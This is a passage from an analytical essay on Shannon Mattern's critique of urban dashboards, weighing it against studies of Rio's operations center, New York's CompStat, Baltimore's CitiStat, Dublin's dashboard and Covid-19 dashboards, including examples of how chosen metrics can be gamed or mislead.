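The chapter's most detailed new case is a dashboard that New York's mayoral staff acquired in 2016. The Mayor's Office built it with design and data firms and the mapping company CARTO. City workers could view daily figures from many agencies as a grid of statistics or on a map, and compare them with earlier days or years. They could also set thresholds. Green marked a figure moving in the right direction, and red marked something that needed attention.

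Mattern suggests that the police might have counted arrests, and the Department of Homeless Services the average length of stay in a shelter. She writes "perhaps", so these are illustrations rather than findings about what New York measured. The shelter figure is still a good example of how a number can improve while nothing else does.

The average length of stay is the total number of days divided by the number of stays. If one man spends 100 days in a shelter and the shelter records a single stay, the average is 100 days. If staff discharge him on paper after 50 days and readmit him the same evening, the records contain two stays of 50 days, and the average falls to 50. The dashboard may then turn green even though he has spent just as long without a home.

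The same number can also get worse when the city succeeds. If the city counts only completed stays, and ten people leave a shelter after 50 days each, the average is 50 days. Then the city finds an apartment for a woman who has been there for 600 days. The average doubles to 100 days (1,100 days over 11 stays), and the dashboard may turn red because the city housed the person who had waited longest.

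The problem in the shelter case is a badly chosen measure, and a better one would avoid both mistakes. The city could add up the days each person spends in shelters during a year, however many times they check in. It could also record where people go when they leave, because a person who leaves for the street also shortens the average stay.

Mattern is harsher about how Mayor Bill de Blasio's staff used the dashboard to track progress on his campaign promises. She writes that they "undoubtedly" translated the promises into outcomes whose measurements would move in favorable directions. They had an incentive to do so, but she is inferring that they did. Tracking the promises is also defensible, since voters had heard them and would normally want a mayor to check whether the government is keeping them.

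The chapter also includes two shorter examples from outside Europe and the Americas. In one, Mattern cites Aakash Solanki on dashboards in Indian cities that track the attendance of the government's own employees through Aadhaar, the national ID number system. This is a clear case of measuring what is easy, because attendance records show that a clerk came to the office but not what work the clerk did there.

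Mattern cites Nashin Mahtani on Indonesian cities that, like Rio, track floods on dashboards. Mahtani also directs PetaBencana, a public disaster map that TRT World describes in *How an Indonesian chatbot uses social media to manage disasters*. When people in Jakarta tweeted the Indonesian word for "flood" and tagged the project's account, a chatbot sent them a link that let them mark the flood on a map and add photographs. Their reports appeared publicly right away. In the essay, Mattern had complained that dashboards leave residents with little to do except supply data or watch it. Jakarta's residents were also supplying and watching data, but the map could help them decide which way to walk home. How much residents can do with a display seems to depend on whether it shows something they want to know.

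### Reviews and later work

Reviewers generally liked the chapter. Archidose's reviewer called it "fascinating" and was surprised at how long dashboards had existed. Reboot's review summarized it as a study of how dashboards "sanitize and decontextualize" information. That is close to the essay's wording, so the central argument evidently survived the rewriting.

Xun Wang, in another review titled *A City Is Not a Computer*, reports that the chapter also warns that too many dashboards may confuse users and make them doubt the value of any of them. This is in some tension with the talisman comparison, since people who doubt their dashboards no longer put faith in them. The chapter also warns that dashboards may reflect or reinforce existing prejudice and inequality. The New York police example suggests how this could happen. If a department counts arrests as success, officers have a reason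 to patrol where arrests are easiest to make, and the resulting figures can make those districts look more criminal than others.

Wang also quotes a sentence that Mattern had revised. In 2015 she wrote that dashboards do little to teach users about the sources of data or the politics of making images and knowledge. In 2021 she kept the first complaint but ended the sentence with "whose interests they serve". This is a more practical question, because a resident can investigate it by asking who paid for a dashboard, who chose its targets and who benefits when a number rises.

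Scarlet Galvan, who works at Grand Valley State University in Michigan, reviewed *A City Is Not a Computer* for *College & Research Libraries*, drawing on experience with dashboards at work. Galvan agrees that "key" indicators are often just the ones that are easiest to measure. For example, library organizations don't consistently track how much money students save when teachers use free textbooks. Galvan also has yet to see a dashboard that displays the time and knowledge needed to maintain it. Such a display might have shown that London's feeds were about to fail.

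The book came out in August 2021, after many readers had spent more than a year looking at charts of Covid-19 cases. Annie Howard, reviewing it for Metropolis in *A New Book by Shannon Mattern Reveals the Consequences of 'Smart Cities'*, applied Mattern's argument to pandemic dashboards. Howard wrote that they, like city dashboards, offer an illusion of total information while narrowing the field of view. Galvan lists Covid-19 dashboards among the many that universities build or buy. Neither reviewer gives evidence that people who followed the case counts treated them as a complete account of the pandemic.

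Koehler is the most critical. In response to Mattern's account of misused public funds at Hudson Yards, a large development in New York, Koehler suggests that more data tracking might prevent corruption. It might, and Baltimore's mayor similarly justified CitiStat as a way to hold the government to account. But it would depend on who could see the data, since a private screen in a mayor's office would do little to expose the mayor. Koehler also objects that the book's problems come from Mattern's local context, because it begins and ends with New York. This is less true of "City Console", which starts in Rio and moves to London, India and Indonesia.

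Koehler's other example is Google's home app, which lets people adjust their heating and lighting and gives them hints about saving energy. Koehler reports Google's claim that the app has measurably cut cities' carbon emissions without a master plan. If the claim is right, data can change how a city works without an official watching screens in a control room. But the example doesn't answer Mattern's question about interests, because a private company designs the app and chooses the hints.

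Mattern has since turned to other subjects. In *Episode 11*, recorded soon after the book appeared, she said she wanted to think less about technology and data and more about ecology and physical materials. Places Journal's *Shannon Mattern* lists her as director of creative research at the Metropolitan New York Library Council, and none of the later essays it lists has a title about dashboards. The most recent, *Extralibrary Loan*, is about libraries and opens at a branch in Brooklyn, where a group of high school students, retirees and other residents meets twice a month to assess the neighborhood's needs and map its landmarks. They take tenant newsletters and community noticeboards as their models.

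## Do studies of working dashboards support the argument?

Mattern's chapter opens in Rio de Janeiro, where outside researchers have studied the city's control room on site. In April 2010, heavy rain caused floods and hundreds of landslides across the state of Rio. More than 200 people died and 15,000 families lost their homes. In the city, the main roads flooded, public transport collapsed, and many people lost power, gas and water. The mayor, Eduardo Paes, asked IBM to help plan a center that could respond faster.

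Before the Rio Operations Center opened, officials from different agencies phoned one another in a crisis. The center put staff from more than 30 agencies in one room. Its chief executive, Pedro Junqueira, said in Alabama Public Radio's *Rio Goes High-Tech, With An Eye Toward Olympics, World Cup* (2013) that he could inform all of them at once by speaking into a microphone.

In *The maintenance of urban circulation* (2016), Luque-Ayala and Marvin describe the center as they found it in April and May 2014. The two Durham University researchers visited the site, watched television broadcasts from it, and interviewed its directors and people from the organizations that had helped design and set it up. More than 400 people worked there around the clock, for 32 municipal agencies, 12 private companies that ran services such as buses and electricity, and a few state agencies. They shared pictures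 from over 800 cameras and a map showing power cuts, garbage trucks and the position of each municipal guard.

The center relied on people as well as screens to coordinate the agencies. Each agency kept its own control room, computer systems and procedures. Representatives of all the agencies met for 15 minutes three times a day to report incidents and what they were doing about them. "Nothing substitutes direct physical contact," the city's civil defense director told the researchers. The center also employed coordinators, experienced in running airports and airlines, who followed each incident and put pressure on slow agencies. These practices fit Mattern's history, in which people do much of the work behind an impressive wall display, but not her picture of officials who govern from the display alone.

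A storm during the fieldwork shows that officials considered more than the readings. On April 14, 2014, forecasters expected hours of moderate rain, and the center put the city on alert. Staff had radar and satellite images and data from more than 130 rain gauges. They could also sound sirens in 101 communities at risk of landslides and send text messages to local volunteers. After hours of discussion, officials decided not to evacuate anyone because they wanted to protect the center's credibility with the public, which the displays didn't measure. This reason is less self-serving than it sounds, since people who have left home for a false alarm may ignore the next siren.

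Other findings support Mattern's claim that a dashboard implies an account of what a city is. The center's director of operations told the researchers that "the city is a building with six million inhabitants", and that anyone who understood operations could adjust to working there. During protests against the 2014 World Cup, the center's director said that staff took no view on whether the demonstrators were right, and that their job was to keep the rest of the city moving around the interruption.

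It is less clear that the screens taught them to think this way. The center hired people from logistics, who may have already thought of the city as a set of flows. Most residents would also want officials who direct traffic around a protest to keep out of the argument.

Luque-Ayala and Marvin also report that the center did not monitor the city's troubled sewers or the new cable cars in some favelas (poor, largely self-built neighborhoods). Traffic got the most attention. The transport department had more representatives than any other municipal agency, and staff worked mostly with its street cameras. A director explained that traffic was the city's main daily bottleneck. That may be true, but traffic is also the problem that street cameras are best at detecting. A city can measure sewer flow as well as rainfall, so leaving out the sewers was a choice.

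### Viewers and drivers

Control rooms are usually closed to the public, but Rio gave journalists 14 desks on a balcony overlooking the main floor. Globo, Brazil's largest television network, broadcast four-minute live reports from the building on weekday mornings, with journalists switching between traffic cameras and rain gauges. During the April storm, news anchors explained how the gauges worked and where they were.

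These broadcasts are good evidence against Mattern's complaint that users learn little about where data come from. Viewers saw the instruments as well as the readings, as visitors to the Outlook Tower did. Luque-Ayala and Marvin therefore conclude that the center made the city's infrastructure more visible. But they argue that the satellite images and aerial views in the broadcasts created "an illusion of total control".

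They didn't test whether anyone was under this illusion, and they say they didn't design their study to capture the public's response. The little evidence about residents is mixed. Many of the people the radio reporter interviewed in 2013 didn't know what the center was. One was a newsstand owner who worked near the site of a deadly building collapse in January 2012. He remembered that help came fast and that the area was closed off within 10 to 15 minutes, but he had never heard of the center that coordinated the response. A few street interviews can't represent a city of six million, but they are a reason to doubt that the center had much influence on how most residents pictured Rio.

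Drivers supplied much of the center's information. From 2013 the center exchanged data with Waze, a navigation app whose users report jams and accidents. It received more than 750,000 alerts a day and gave Waze its plans for road closures and diversions. If many alerts came from one place, staff could be more confident that an incident was real and serious. The city's head of digital technology said that the exchange took Rio from 650 official cameras to over a million.

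Luque-Ayala and Marvin worry that such schemes reduce citizens to sensors, which is close to Mattern's complaint that dashboards leave residents few roles. Paes had promised residents more when he coined the word "polisdigitocracy" for a digital version of ancient Greek democracy. Castro (2019), in *Río de Janeiro como smart city*, asks whether residents were taking part in it or only passively donating data. The exchange with Waze was useful to both sides, because a driver who reported a jam could also learn about a closed road. But a driver can't use an alert to argue that the city should spend less on roads and more on trains.

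### The center since 2014

The center has since added "resilience" to its name and now has many more cameras. In *O Centro de Operações e Resiliência (COR-Rio) frente aos eventos extremos*, Oliveira, Machado and Ribeiro (2025) count 2,500 cameras, 162 sirens and more than 30 participating agencies and companies. *Urban resilience in major events*, a case study of the center during Rio's 2024 G20 summit, reports more than 4,000 cameras and over 40 agencies. The difference may come from counting different equipment or from the extra agencies that joined for the summit.

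Meetings evidently still matter, since staff held 90 with other agencies to prepare for the G20 events. According to the case study, this coordination kept the city safe and moving. But the study is based on the center's own records and on observation, and includes no comparison with a similar event run without the center.

Since March 2023 the room has also had its own version of the idiot light. Rio City Hall's *COR gains an LED sign in the Situation Room* (2023) describes a sign on the 104-square-meter video wall that changes color with the state of the city, through five stages from green for normality to purple for a crisis beyond the city's capacity to respond. One color can't show what is wrong. When the city moved to the second stage during the G20 summit, residents couldn't have told from the color alone that the cause was a security decree and not a storm. But the stages come with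 advice about what to do, and the center also posts explanations. Oliveira and colleagues found that it posted more than 200 updates on X during four days of heavy rain in April 2025. Residents could look up the reason for the color and respond by staying home.

The center's role in policing has changed more. In 2014 it was minor, because Brazil's constitution gives the main responsibility for policing to the state and federal governments. Luque-Ayala and Marvin thought this was why the center could present itself as a model of transparency. State military police now have a permanent place at the operations desk, and the building also houses CIVITAS, a surveillance unit that the city created in June 2024 to help police and the courts.

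In January 2026 CIVITAS opened new premises covering almost a whole floor. According to Prefeitura do Rio's *Prefeitura inaugura nova sede da CIVITAS e triplica capacidade operacional* (2026), its staff grew from 38 to 110 and its annual budget from 16 million to 180 million reais. It began with the city's 5,300 existing cameras and now has more than 10,000 devices, including speed cameras. The deputy mayor said the operations center had been Brazil's leading example of city monitoring for 15 years, and that CIVITAS should be its leading example of surveillance for the next 15.

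Some of the new cameras use artificial intelligence to interpret live and recorded video, using details such as a vehicle's type and color or a person's clothing, according to an October 2025 city announcement (Prefeitura do Rio, 2025). The electricity company Light, the ride-hailing service 99 and the security firm Gabriel were the first private companies to supply CIVITAS with data, including images and records of movement (Moura, *Parceria com empresas integra dados para combater crimes no Rio*, 2026). In November 2026, the operations center also authorized trials of monitoring platforms from two technology companies, partly to measure crowding on beaches (Correio do Brasil, *Rio testa tecnologia para medir lotação nas praias*, 2026).

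Mattern's argument applies more strongly to CIVITAS than to the flood maps. The city says the unit's reports are auditable, generated "without human interference", and used as evidence in criminal cases. But people decided where to put the cameras and what the software should look for. A defendant has more reason than a commuter to ask how the data was produced, and is probably less likely to find out from the morning news. The city also reports that CIVITAS has supported more than 3,500 cases, always at the official request of police or the courts. That figure doesn't show how many cases the unit helped to solve or how often it pointed to the wrong person.

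### CompStat and CitiStat

Staff in Rio mostly use their displays to respond to events, while New York's police use CompStat to judge their own managers. At regular meetings, senior officers question precinct commanders about the crime figures and maps for their areas and ask how they plan to deal with any increase. A commander with bad figures and no good answer risks losing their job.

Baltimore has applied a similar method to its whole city government since 1999, through weekly CitiStat meetings. *Urban informatics, governmentality and the logics of urban control* (Kitchin, Coletta and McArdle, 2017) reports that dozens of other American cities have adopted similar systems. These systems are based on the belief that constant monitoring, with rewards and penalties, will lead staff to work better.

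It may also lead them to record their work differently. In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 is a felony. Suppose a precinct has 100 such thefts a year, ten of them of phones worth $1,100. If officers start recording each phone's value as $900, the precinct will report 90 felony thefts, a 10 percent drop, although the number of thefts hasn't changed. Nobody looking at the map can tell why the commander's figures improved.

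John Eterno, Arvind Verma and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York police officers about such practices. Many who had served under CompStat said they knew of colleagues who had altered crime reports to make the figures look better, and the researchers connected this with pressure from management. Retired officers can speak more freely than serving ones, but those with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and several officers may describe the same incident. The survey is therefore good evidence that manipulation happened, but a poor guide to how many reports were false.

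It can't show that the fall in crime was an illusion, either. Murders in New York also fell sharply after 1994, and a murder is much harder to reclassify than a theft. But the fall doesn't prove that CompStat worked, since crime declined in many American cities in the same period.

Manipulation is a more serious problem than the omissions Mattern describes, because a falsified figure appears on the dashboard and looks as reliable as the others. It is also easier to fix than the omission of something like beauty. A city can have auditors compare police reports with emergency calls, or make careers depend less on a single number.

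### Dublin

The dashboard that first interested Mattern in the subject had no targets. *The praxis and politics of building urban dashboards* (Kitchin, Maalsen and McArdle, 2016) describes how Kitchin and McArdle built it while Maalsen observed as an ethnographer. She attended 13 meetings, and the team kept its correspondence. The paper records in detail how people choose what goes on a dashboard, though Kitchin and McArdle were writing about their own work.

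The builders wanted the dashboard to show how Dublin was performing, how it compared with other places and what was happening at that moment. The city council had already listed 37 indicators it wanted. The team found data for only 10 of them that were available at least once a year for the city or smaller areas. For education, health and population, a census held every five years was almost the only suitable source. The team later lost one of the 10 indicators, water consumption, because of privatization.

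This explains many of the gaps better than Mattern's contrast between what officials can and can't measure. Dublin's council knew which indicators it wanted, and most were measurable, but no one was producing the figures often enough or in enough local detail. Users who saw only the finished website would not have known about the other 27 indicators.

In March 2014 the researchers building Dublin's dashboard discussed adding targets with council officials. The council had none ready, and the researchers thought that setting targets for a city was a political decision they had no right to make, so they dropped the idea. They believe the site might have become a tool for managing performance if the council had already had targets. So whether Dublin's dashboard would resemble Baltimore's or the Flemish City Monitor depended partly on whether the council had existing targets to use.

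Building the dashboard also prompted the council to reflect on how it produced and managed data. Its departments worked separately, and the team often struggled to find who held a particular dataset. A few departments were reluctant to share, sometimes because they were wary of public scrutiny. The council already knew that its data were scattered, and had appointed a smart city coordinator and a manager for its open data store before the project began. But the discussions helped staff think about what to change, and the project led to the release of new data. Mattern's argument hardly accounts for this benefit, because it came from making the dashboard rather than from looking at it.

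Some of the labor stayed hidden, as it had in Chile's operations room. A week before the launch, the developer was adjusting the colors on travel maps and complained that "these little things take so much time and no-one sees it".

The builders concluded that their dashboard gave a partial view of Dublin, shaped by their own choices, and that it was still useful to managers, companies and residents. Kitchin, Coletta and McArdle add that people use its data to assess the city administration and to press for reforms through political and media campaigns, though they give no example of a successful campaign. If they are right, residents can do more with a dashboard than watch it, but the 2016 article itself calls for research on how people use dashboards day to day.

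Dublin also has a traffic control room, which is much more like a cockpit. Software adjusts the traffic lights using data from 800 sensors, most of them in the road. Operators with 380 cameras can also change the timing themselves, so unlike a mayor looking at a poverty map, they can act directly on what they see.

Even the traffic-light settings reflect a judgment about whose time matters. A full cycle can last from 40 to 130 seconds, but it rarely lasts more than 80 because staff decided that pedestrians would otherwise wait too long. Drivers waiting at a red light see no sign of that decision, though it seems reasonable and the city could easily explain it.

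### Pandemic dashboards

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could compare many dashboards at once. In July 2020, Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues reviewed 158 public dashboards from 53 countries for *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards* (2021). They found the dashboards through their professional networks and divided them among 17 experts in health care data, who together read more than 20 languages. The experts recorded the purpose, contents and design of each assigned dashboard, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it could help people make decisions. They then met to discuss and revise the ratings.

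| What the dashboards included | Number out of 158 |
|---|---|
| Data on the spread of the disease | 155 |
| Data on the management of the health system | 85 |
| Data on social and economic effects | 7 |
| Data on people's behavior | 2 |
| The sources of their data | 119 |
| Text explaining the quality and meaning of the data | 31 |
| A statement of both purpose and audience | 20 |

The low figures for social and economic effects support Mattern's argument about selection. In July 2020 lockdowns were putting people out of work and keeping children out of school, but a typical pandemic dashboard showed neither. The figures on sources are more mixed. Three-quarters of the dashboards named their sources, which is better than Mattern's account would suggest, but only a fifth helped users judge the data.

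The review is only indirect evidence about urban dashboards, because just seven of the 158 it covered were municipal. It also describes dashboards from early in the pandemic, when many builders were working in a hurry. The experts looked only at each main page and whatever was one click away, so they may have missed explanations deeper in the sites.

A later review suggests that haste wasn't the main cause. Praharaj, Solis and Wentz (2023), in *Deploying geospatial visualization dashboards to combat the socioeconomic impacts of COVID-19*, examined 68 dashboards, many run by American states, when most already reported vaccinations. Only three covered the economy and employment, and none broke down its figures by income. Forty-one lacked metadata, which records where data came from, who made them and how good they are.

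Praharaj and colleagues then built a dashboard for Arizona that tracked changes in earnings, evictions, food shortages and delayed medical care. Their project shows that the missing subjects could be measured. Other builders had left them out because they saw the pandemic as a matter for health departments, or because those departments had access only to their own data.

The Dutch government's dashboard shows that builders could also document their figures. *Development and Actionability of the Dutch COVID-19 Dashboard* assessed the version of December 17, 2020, against seven features that Ivanković and colleagues had found in the most useful dashboards. The dashboard gave the sources and methods for every indicator, and many of the datasets were public. But it used too much jargon for general readers, and it didn't link trends to policy decisions, so a resident couldn't learn from it whether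 cases fell after restaurants closed.

These reviews rely on experts' opinions of what would help people to act. The panel judged 20 of the 158 dashboards highly "actionable", but it didn't ask users whether the dashboards had changed their plans. If someone canceled a family visit because of a crude map of local cases, the map was more useful to them than an expert might have predicted.
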